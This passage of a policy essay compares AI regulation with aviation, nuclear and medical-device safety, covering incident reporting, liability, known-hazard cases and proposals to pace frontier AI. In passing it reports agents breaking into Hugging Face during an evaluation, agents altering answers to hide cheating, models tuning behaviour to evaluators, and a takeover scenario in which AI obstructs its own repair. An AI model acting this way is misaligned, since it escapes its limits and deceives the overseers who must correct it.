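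Detailed rules can also keep bad practices in place, because standards bodies often take years to update a standard and AI can change in months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals constant but let auditors change their methods, and a certificate would lapse when the company changes the model significantly. The Otter case shows that a regulator can revise a binding rule when a better remedy appears, although three years would be a very long wait in AI.

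### Requiring developers to show that risk is low

The FAA has to find an unsafe condition before it issues a directive. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal Hatz summarises, would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Under *affirmative safety*, a principle of modern nuclear regulation, developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the approval of a design before it flies, which is earlier than any of the steps that followed the Otter crash. In the invented pharmacy case, the developer would have to show, before any parent used the chatbot, that it gives wrong doses in Welsh less often than, say, once in a thousand answers, and the nurse would no longer have to prove that it gives them.

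Affirmative safety would reduce a company's incentive to avoid testing. A firm that runs no tests today has no bad results to explain, but under affirmative safety it would not be allowed to operate.

Demonstrating safety is the hard part. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million correct answers in a row, and nobody can run three million trials of a catastrophe. For the worst risks, developers would have to rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, and a regulator would have to judge whether it is sound. Some researchers cited in Hatz's review warn that AI makes this harder than usual, because the models are opaque and the safety goals may be ambiguous.

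Narayanan and Kapoor object to precautionary licensing in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call government action "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before harm appears, burdens people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their main comparison is with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium.

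AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, governments would therefore have to control openly published models too, and perhaps research. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy. They add that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software for fear of helping criminals. It eventually had to back down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

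Supporters of oversight can answer parts of this. Sastry and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, argue that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that releasing a trained model could undermine hardware controls. On responsibility, Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators who fail to secure a plant are liable for harm that third parties cause, and propose treating AI companies the same way. On waiting until harm appears, Brundage and colleagues note that medicines needed approval before sale only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

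Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is persuasive against attempts to stop capabilities from spreading to people who might misuse them. It is weaker against a rule that developers must show they can contain their own agents, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. The developer is directly responsible for such harm, and the rule would do some good even if a rival abroad ignored it. The two sides are also closer than the word "licensing" suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor support audits and consider voluntary government tests before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

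### Incident reports and lawsuits

Proposals for mandatory AI incident reporting are modelled on the manufacturer's duty to tell the FAA about defects. Hatz describes work by Ortega, who studied reporting in nuclear power and aviation and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Without such a list, a company can decide afterwards that an event was too minor to report. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives an adult dose for a child and the parent notices the mistake on the packet, nobody is hurt, but the mistake is as much evidence of the flaw as an injury would be.

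A legal duty to report works best for events that are hard to hide. Engineers who notice a near miss that nobody else saw may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for reporting it. Aviation therefore has a voluntary reporting system that protects those who report, alongside the compulsory one, and AI would probably need both.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, involves none of the steps that followed the Otter crash. It works through court rulings and through the care companies take to avoid being sued. Kierans and colleagues argue that it already gives voluntary AI standards some legal force in the United States. Judges there consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the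 cargo lost. By the same reasoning, an AI company that skipped a cheap and well-known safeguard could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

The threat of liability weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $100 million a year on a fix that removed the risk.

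Nuclear law deals with part of this problem. Many nuclear liability regimes make the operator liable, cap the total liability, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz reports that Trout has examined them as precedents for AI. Insurance makes victims more likely to receive some compensation, and it gives insurers a reason to demand an audit before selling a policy. But Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the American cap on nuclear liability does nothing to limit the actual risk, and some insurers have excluded AI from their policies.

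Lawsuits can also discourage the openness that investigators depend on. U.S. law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in suits for damages, so victims' lawyers have to prove their case with other evidence. A government that wanted both strong liability for AI developers and frank accounts of what went wrong would probably need a similar rule.

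## The case that organisations leave known hazards in place

Some safety scientists who study disasters in spaceflight, medicine, nuclear power and finance often find that somebody inside the organisation had identified the hazard long before. They doubt that a company or regulator will usually remove a hazard once it knows of it and has a duty to act, as supporters of binding oversight expect. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues apply this work to AI. They argue that people misremember catastrophes such as Chernobyl as freak accidents, when in fact insiders knew the risks but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. If they are right, more AI safety research could identify more hazards without leading to many more fixes.

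Kroll and colleagues criticise mainstream AI safety research. They reject its concern with AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right, and they argue that it concentrates on components, such as a model's benchmark score, when accidents arise from the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines. They name six organisational causes, each with cases from other industries and signs to look for in AI.

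| Cause | How a hazard stays in place | Past case | Sign in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Knowledge of the risk is scattered or hidden, or rests on bad assumptions | The space shuttle Challenger | Managers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Growth, profit and deadlines outweigh safety work | The Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
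| Permanent rush | Teams make up lost time by cutting safety margins | The submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul | Leaders justify haste by pointing to an "AI race" |
| No bad news | Staff hide or soften unwelcome findings | Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff changed a model's assumptions after it revealed a weakness | Research on harms goes through lawyers and press officers |
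| Safe parts, unsafe whole | Parts that each work as designed interact badly | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models stand in for oversight of the whole system |
| Kicking the can | Designers leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame | Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, after which the safety driver faced charges | A "human in the loop" answers for the model's errors |

The list comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how common each cause is. Its value depends on how well it explains particular failures, three of which are unusually well documented.

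### The Challenger O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Each joint had two rings, the second as a backup. In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint bent open instead of closing, which loosened the rings. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

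Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later found their documents. In October 1977 one of the engineers, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended a new joint. In January 1978 he drafted a memo, signed by a branch chief, warning that a poor seal could lead to "catastrophic failure". They sent a second, angrier memo a year later. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

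On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Staff left this out of the top-level review before the next flight and did not enter it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. In December 1982 Marshall's managers formally accepted Ray's five-year-old conclusion that the second ring was not a dependable backup, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

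After worse damage in 1985, Marshall's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the commission found that he regularly waived it. The official who headed the flight readiness review knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). On a conference call on 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the O-rings, but their own executives and Marshall's managers overruled them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

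Engineers had found the hazard and proposed a fix. The repair failed because the people with authority over the design never accepted that the shuttle should stop flying without the fix. As tests and flights revealed more damage, NASA and Thiokol increased what the commission called "the amount of damage considered 'acceptable'".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes the new standard. At NASA, Vaughan found a repeating cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, NASA compared the new damage with the damage it had accepted last time, and no longer with the original expectation that hot gas would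 never touch the O-rings.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". In Vaughan's account, analysis of the damage and a run of successful missions had convinced both engineers and managers that flying was safe. More honest managers would therefore probably have made the same decisions.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and X-rays required a beam current about a hundred times stronger. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. AECL's previous model had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.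 *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason.

In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt a burst of heat during treatment. She eventually lost a breast and the use of an arm. When the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have fired without spreading its beam, its engineers said it could not. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received another overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it blamed a switch and changed the design. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

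That September a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January, but AECL did not install one.

Meanwhile a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had reported strange burns. AECL replied in February 1986 that no malfunction could have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, according to Leveson and Turner. A month later an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray, quickly changed it to "e" for electron, and started a treatment meant to deliver 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment. AECL's staff again said that an overdose was impossible, and the centre put the machine back into service.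 Four days later, the same fault gave another man a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault by editing the prescription very fast.

The main failure in this case was at the adoption stage, since a remedy existed and three parties had asked for it. AECL announced the turntable device in February 1987, 17 months after the consultant recommended it and a month after another overdose at Yakima. A week later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the company to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had added hardware protection and corrected the software. Poor reporting made the delay easier. Hospitals had no legal duty to report device failures at the time, and congressional auditors found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.

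### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an awkward case for supporters of binding oversight because its problems arose within the American aviation system they admire. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a pilot's command when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots should react within four seconds. Boeing's engineers noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found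 no sign that they told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". In 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, but Boeing did not change the design. The next year, managers approved a change that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the change.

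In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Within eight days the FAA issued an order reminding pilots how to respond, and it decided that Boeing must redesign the software. In December FAA staff estimated that, without the redesign, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life. They expected the new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

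By then the FAA had accepted the hazard, and a full fix was on its way. But the partial fix did not work, and nobody had checked whether it would. The FAA had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly, while Boeing had a test result that suggested otherwise.

The committee's explanation is similar to that of Kroll and colleagues. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five factors as production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. The last two are risks in copying the aviation system for AI. Both Boeing and the FAA concluded after the first crash that the certification had broken no rules, so a company can comply with binding regulation and still leave a known hazard in place.

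### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect accidents even where managers listen to their engineers. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* one, each failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Where both conditions hold, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. MCAS, for example, was itself added to improve how the plane handled.

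Perrow's argument is about failures to discover hazards, but engineers had described the O-ring problem for years. The argument fits the Therac-25 better, because the fault there lay in the timing between parts of a program and appeared only when an operator typed quickly.

Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Kroll and colleagues summarise this work as showing that "high-reliability" organisations treat small anomalies as information, value maintenance as well as novelty, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone. Everyone in these organisations watches for hazards, but it is clear who makes decisions. These researchers agree with Perrow that accidents emerge from complexity, but think added controls can reduce the risk. Kroll and colleagues side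 with Leveson, who holds that a control helps if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system. A redesign that removes the hazard is even better, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

Kroll and colleagues add that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain concerns will stop the work. Large technology companies already do this for outages by giving each service an "error budget", a set amount of failure. When a service exceeds it, engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so has consequences. The arrangement works because outages hurt the business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

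If a company runs thousands of AI agents that use one another's output and act faster than its staff can follow, Perrow's theory predicts serious accidents from combinations that nobody tested, however conscientious the staff. It also suggests that using another model to watch the agents would be unlikely to prevent these accidents, and it favours slower handovers and separate systems. If the high-reliability researchers are right, two companies with the same technology could have very different safety records, and the company that investigates near misses and lets its safety team stop a release would do better.

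Vaughan's work suggests that the company's standards would slip gradually. Suppose the company allows harmful answers to 1% of test questions, and a new model gives them to 1.5%. Managers review the results, find that nobody has been hurt, and release it. The next model reaches 2%, which they compare with 1.5% rather than the original 1%. A few releases later, 4% looks ordinary, although no one decided to quadruple the limit. This is probably the easiest of the predictions to check, because outsiders could compare the limits and results that a company publishes over several years.

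### Selection and hindsight

Researchers chose the three cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often organisations leave known hazards in place. Suppose an agency received 1,000 sound warnings, acted on 950 and ignored 50, five of which ended in disaster. Historians would find an ignored warning behind each of the five disasters. They would find the same if the agency had ignored 950 warnings and five of those had ended in disaster. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 5% one also requires a count of the hazards that were fixed, which recall records provide for cars with Takata airbags.

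The Challenger investigation shows that looking only at failures can hide a hazard as well as exaggerate one. The presidential commission plotted O-ring damage against temperature, first for the damaged flights alone and then for all flights. The first plot shows no clear pattern, since damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. In the second, the undamaged flights all cluster at warmer temperatures, which makes the danger of cold clear.

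High-reliability research has the opposite bias, because an organisation with few accidents may just have been lucky. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the absence of an accident does not prove that safety measures worked, even though an accident proves that they failed.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because once people know which part failed, the warnings about it stand out from all the others. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the shuttle was experimental and had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so neither O-ring erosion nor the foam debris that later led to the loss of Columbia looked like a signal of danger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers lacked the data to persuade managers that the cold made a launch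 unsafe. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission was harsher and concluded that the accident was predictable and that managers knew or should have known about its cause. A fairer test of "should have known" would give reviewers all the shuttle's anomalies without telling them the outcome, and see whether they picked out the O-rings.

The FAA's estimate also sounds worse now than it may have at the time. Its 15 crashes were spread over as many as 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft for 30 years). An average of about 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July 2019 comes to roughly 200 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the new software arrived was therefore about

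15 × 200 / 144,000 ≈ 0.02

or a chance of around 2%. That is a very high risk for an airliner, but it is a long way from a prediction that another would crash within months.

Defenders of the known-hazard view have good replies to the hindsight objection. The 2% depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If half of them failed, the same arithmetic would give about one expected crash, and Boeing had evidence in 2012 that the assumption was doubtful. Some warnings were also explicit at the time. Ray's memo mentioned catastrophic failure eight years before the launch, and AECL already knew about Hamilton when it assured hospitals that there had been no other injuries. Where the warnings were ambiguous, Vaughan's theory explains why competent people would leave the hazard in place, so the ambiguity supports the view more than it undermines it.

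Proponents' best evidence on selection bias comes from the Therac-20, an older machine that had the same software error as the Therac-25 but hurt nobody. Students at the University of Chicago practised on one, and their unusual typing kept blowing its fuses. A physicist eventually traced the cause to the shared error. The machine's independent hardware had stopped the beam every time. This comparison supports the claim that AECL's decision to leave such protection out of the Therac-25 mattered, but it doesn't show how often organisations neglect known hazards.

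They can also answer that the rate matters less when a single failure is catastrophic, since even the imaginary agency that acts on 95% of its warnings has five disasters. This argument is strong when applied to hazards that could kill many people at once, but it is no reason to think that companies leave most ordinary flaws in AI systems unrepaired.

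## The case that AI moves too fast for the usual process of repair

Even an organisation that acts on every sound warning needs time to find a fix, test it and get it to users. Some of the people closest to AI development now doubt there will be enough time. They worry that by the time engineers have fixed one model, a more capable and more dangerous one will already be running, so they want development to slow down or stop until the fixes exist. They can hold this view without thinking that companies hide bad news or that regulators are weak.

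Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Research and audits mostly serve the first two. People who want a slowdown think those two have fallen behind and that restraint has to make up the difference.

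### Fifty years for aviation

Barak argues that AI has many more ways to fail than aviation and far less time to deal with them. By Barak's figure, aviation cut its fatality rate roughly a hundredfold over about 50 years, which is about 9% a year, or a halving every seven and a half years. Aviation also had one clear outcome to measure, whether an airliner crashed. AI can fail by giving a child an adult dose of a drug, by helping a fraudster or by breaking into another company's computers. Progress in one area can hide a decline in another, as happened when researchers trained models to sound warm and made them less accurate.

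A calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that quarterly sales of AI computing power doubled every nine months for seven years, which is roughly how long the American workplace-safety regulator has tended to take over a new rule. Seven years is 84 months, or a little over nine doublings:

2^(84/9) ≈ 645

Sales of computing power would grow more than 600-fold while the regulator wrote its rule. Over the same period, an industry that improved its safety at aviation's pace would cut the harm per unit of computing power by just under half. If harm otherwise rose in proportion to computing power, the chips sold in the final quarter of that period would cause about 340 times as much harm as those sold in the first. That assumption probably overstates the harm, because companies use much of their new computing power to do the same tasks better.

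Years may also be the wrong unit. Aviation learned largely from accidents and had to wait for them to happen, whereas an AI developer can put a million questions to a model overnight and might get through fifty years' worth of lessons much sooner. But faster testing does not help parliaments pass laws more quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He contrasted their slowness with the progress of AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code.

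### Who wants to slow down, and how

Dario Amodei has called for slowing AI development, though in January he considered this fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026).

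Amodei adopted the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

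Amodei proposes to keep building AI, but slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside the firm with roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports in November that the evaluators have begun work, and he still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

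Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, would go further and have companies pause algorithmic progress, the search for better methods of building and training models. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about a third if nobody slows down. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them, as he explained in a Toronto lecture reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026).

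The pause would last until companies can protect their research secrets and their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If a company held back a dangerous system for repairs, thieves could release it or a rival state could continue the work, and the delay would achieve little. Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong, so his pause is partly meant to make a later pause possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a stricter condition, which also requires methods for making AI do what people intend to be ready.

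Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, doubts that companies can repair current AI well enough. He told the UN Security Council in September that they admit to catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wants treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear arms (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He also joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

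But Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time, so his October letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses the researchers themselves. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He invites staff to join efforts such as LawZero, his non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Safety engineers prefer safe design to added guards, and Bengio is asking for safe design, whereas Amodei would mostly improve the guards. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, but Bengio says it lacks time and people.

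### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei's second essay puts numbers on pacing. He suggests a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain:

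| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates assume that companies apply the wait to every model throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this counts as only two or three days of delay, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

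These delays are short compared with repair times in older industries. After the Otter crash, the FAA took about three years to require a lasting fix. But Amodei's waiting period is meant to give people a chance to examine a model before that model helps build its successor, not to cover a whole repair. The regulator could also lengthen it.

How much a delay helps depends on how long the repair would take. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI becomes capable of catastrophe in two years and that an adequate fix is equally likely to take anything from zero to ten years. The fix then has a 20% chance of arriving first. A two-month delay in AI development raises this to about 22%, and a two-year delay raises it to 40%. If the fix is instead equally likely to take anything from zero to three years, the chance is 67% without a delay, and a one-year delay makes it certain.

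Much of the disagreement about remedies is over how long repair will take. Amodei believes even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. No one has a good estimate of the repair time, because no one has yet shown how to make a superintelligent system safe.

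The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop even without an agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days at each of six generations of models would add only 84 days. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander has argued against. A company that stops alone no longer adds to the danger, but if its rivals continue at the same speed, the world gains little time for repairs, so SURA depends heavily on the awareness it raises.

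### What makes AI harder to repair

People keep looking for ways around an AI safeguard. A clamp nut can work loose, but no one is experimenting with new ways to unscrew it in flight. An attacker can turn the pharmacy's testing arithmetic around. If a safeguard fails at random once in a thousand attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

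A safeguard that fails rarely enough for honest customers may not stop a determined criminal. In this respect, AI is more like computer security, where defenders have faced hostile users for decades, than like aviation.

Developers also understand little of what goes on inside their models. NTSB investigators could trace a crash to a missing wire ring, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. When retraining stops a bad answer, the developer may not know whether the flaw is gone or has only stopped showing in the test. This is even harder to determine if the model can recognise tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

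Some AI harms would be irreversible. Regulators can ground an aircraft type after its first crash, but no one can recall stolen model weights, and an AI takeover would by definition leave nobody able to order the repair. Christiano also fears that an AI system, unlike older technologies, could obstruct its own repair by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion, so the public could not tell whether the system or the government was to blame.

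Advocates of a slowdown disagree with LeCun most clearly on this point. His iterative refinement depends on early failures that people survive and learn from, and the Hugging Face break-in was one. Narayanan and Kapoor are somewhat reassured that it came so early, while Amodei takes it as a sign of how little time may remain before a similar failure does serious damage. Both readings fit what happened, because they differ over how fast the agents' abilities will grow and how soon companies will improve their controls.

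### What makes AI easier to repair

Other features of AI make repair easier. Most people use the leading models through the developer's own servers, so a single update can reach every user within hours. The FAA had to get each Otter operator to open up and inspect its aircraft. The advantage is smaller when business customers can stay on an old version, as the pharmacy did for six months, and there is also a risk that a bad update will reach everyone at once.

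Developers can log how people use a hosted model. When a nurse reports that the model gave a wrong dose, the developer can in principle search past conversations for similar mistakes, estimate how often they occur and test the corrected model on the same questions. Air accident investigators rarely have such complete records of near misses. But privacy rules and customer contracts restrict what a developer may keep, and outsiders usually see none of those records. Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents involved in the 2026 incidents altered their answers to hide their cheating.

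AI can also do some of the repair work, from patching software to testing other models. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Patel describes Christiano's hope that AI systems will solve the hardest problem, how to control superintelligence, while they are rapidly improving themselves, since Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds. This would shorten the repair time when it matters most. But people would have to trust these systems before knowing whether they should, and the same systems would be making the danger arrive faster.

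### Why openly released models lose the central update

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, so the developer cannot correct it remotely, withdraw it or see what people ask it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who liked the flaw will keep the old one. In the invented case, an honest pharmacy would probably install the correction, but a fraudster whose scam depended on a weak safeguard would not.

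Users of open models can also remove protections that worked at release. In the 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained that they can delete the code that contains safety conditions, or train the model further until it loses its safety training. He also said that open models speed up research, including his own group's safety research, and help to spread power. Outside researchers can study an open model's internals without asking its maker, which should help them find flaws and devise remedies, even though openness makes it much harder to get those remedies adopted.

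Open release limits how long some repairs to hosted models remain effective. If a developer stops its model from helping with a certain attack, and an open model can give the same help a year later, the repair has delayed that help by one year. Society could use that year to build resilience, but only if other institutions move that quickly.

### Objections to slowing down

Sceptics reply that there is more time than this. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Christiano's own estimate leaves about a two-thirds chance that superintelligence will not arrive within a year. Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with hazards from wide use, such as bad medical advice. It gives less protection against accidents inside AI companies, which can happen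 without wider adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Delaying AI also has downsides. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, accepts that over-regulation does harm but considers that harm tiny next to the harm from under-regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) also thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely, because people would not forget a technology with so much to offer.

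The trade-off is easier to see with figures. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Against a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points:

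30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4%

Anyone who shares Christiano's estimates will find that a low bar, provided the delay lowers the risk. If a less careful developer uses the year to take the lead, the delay could raise the risk instead. The case for waiting therefore depends more on security, verification and international agreement than on the value of the postponed benefits.

The best objection is that engineers learn to fix systems by running them. Amodei makes a version of this objection when he argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. He says the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If everyone had stopped in 2023, researchers would have missed most of what they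 now know about how agents misbehave.

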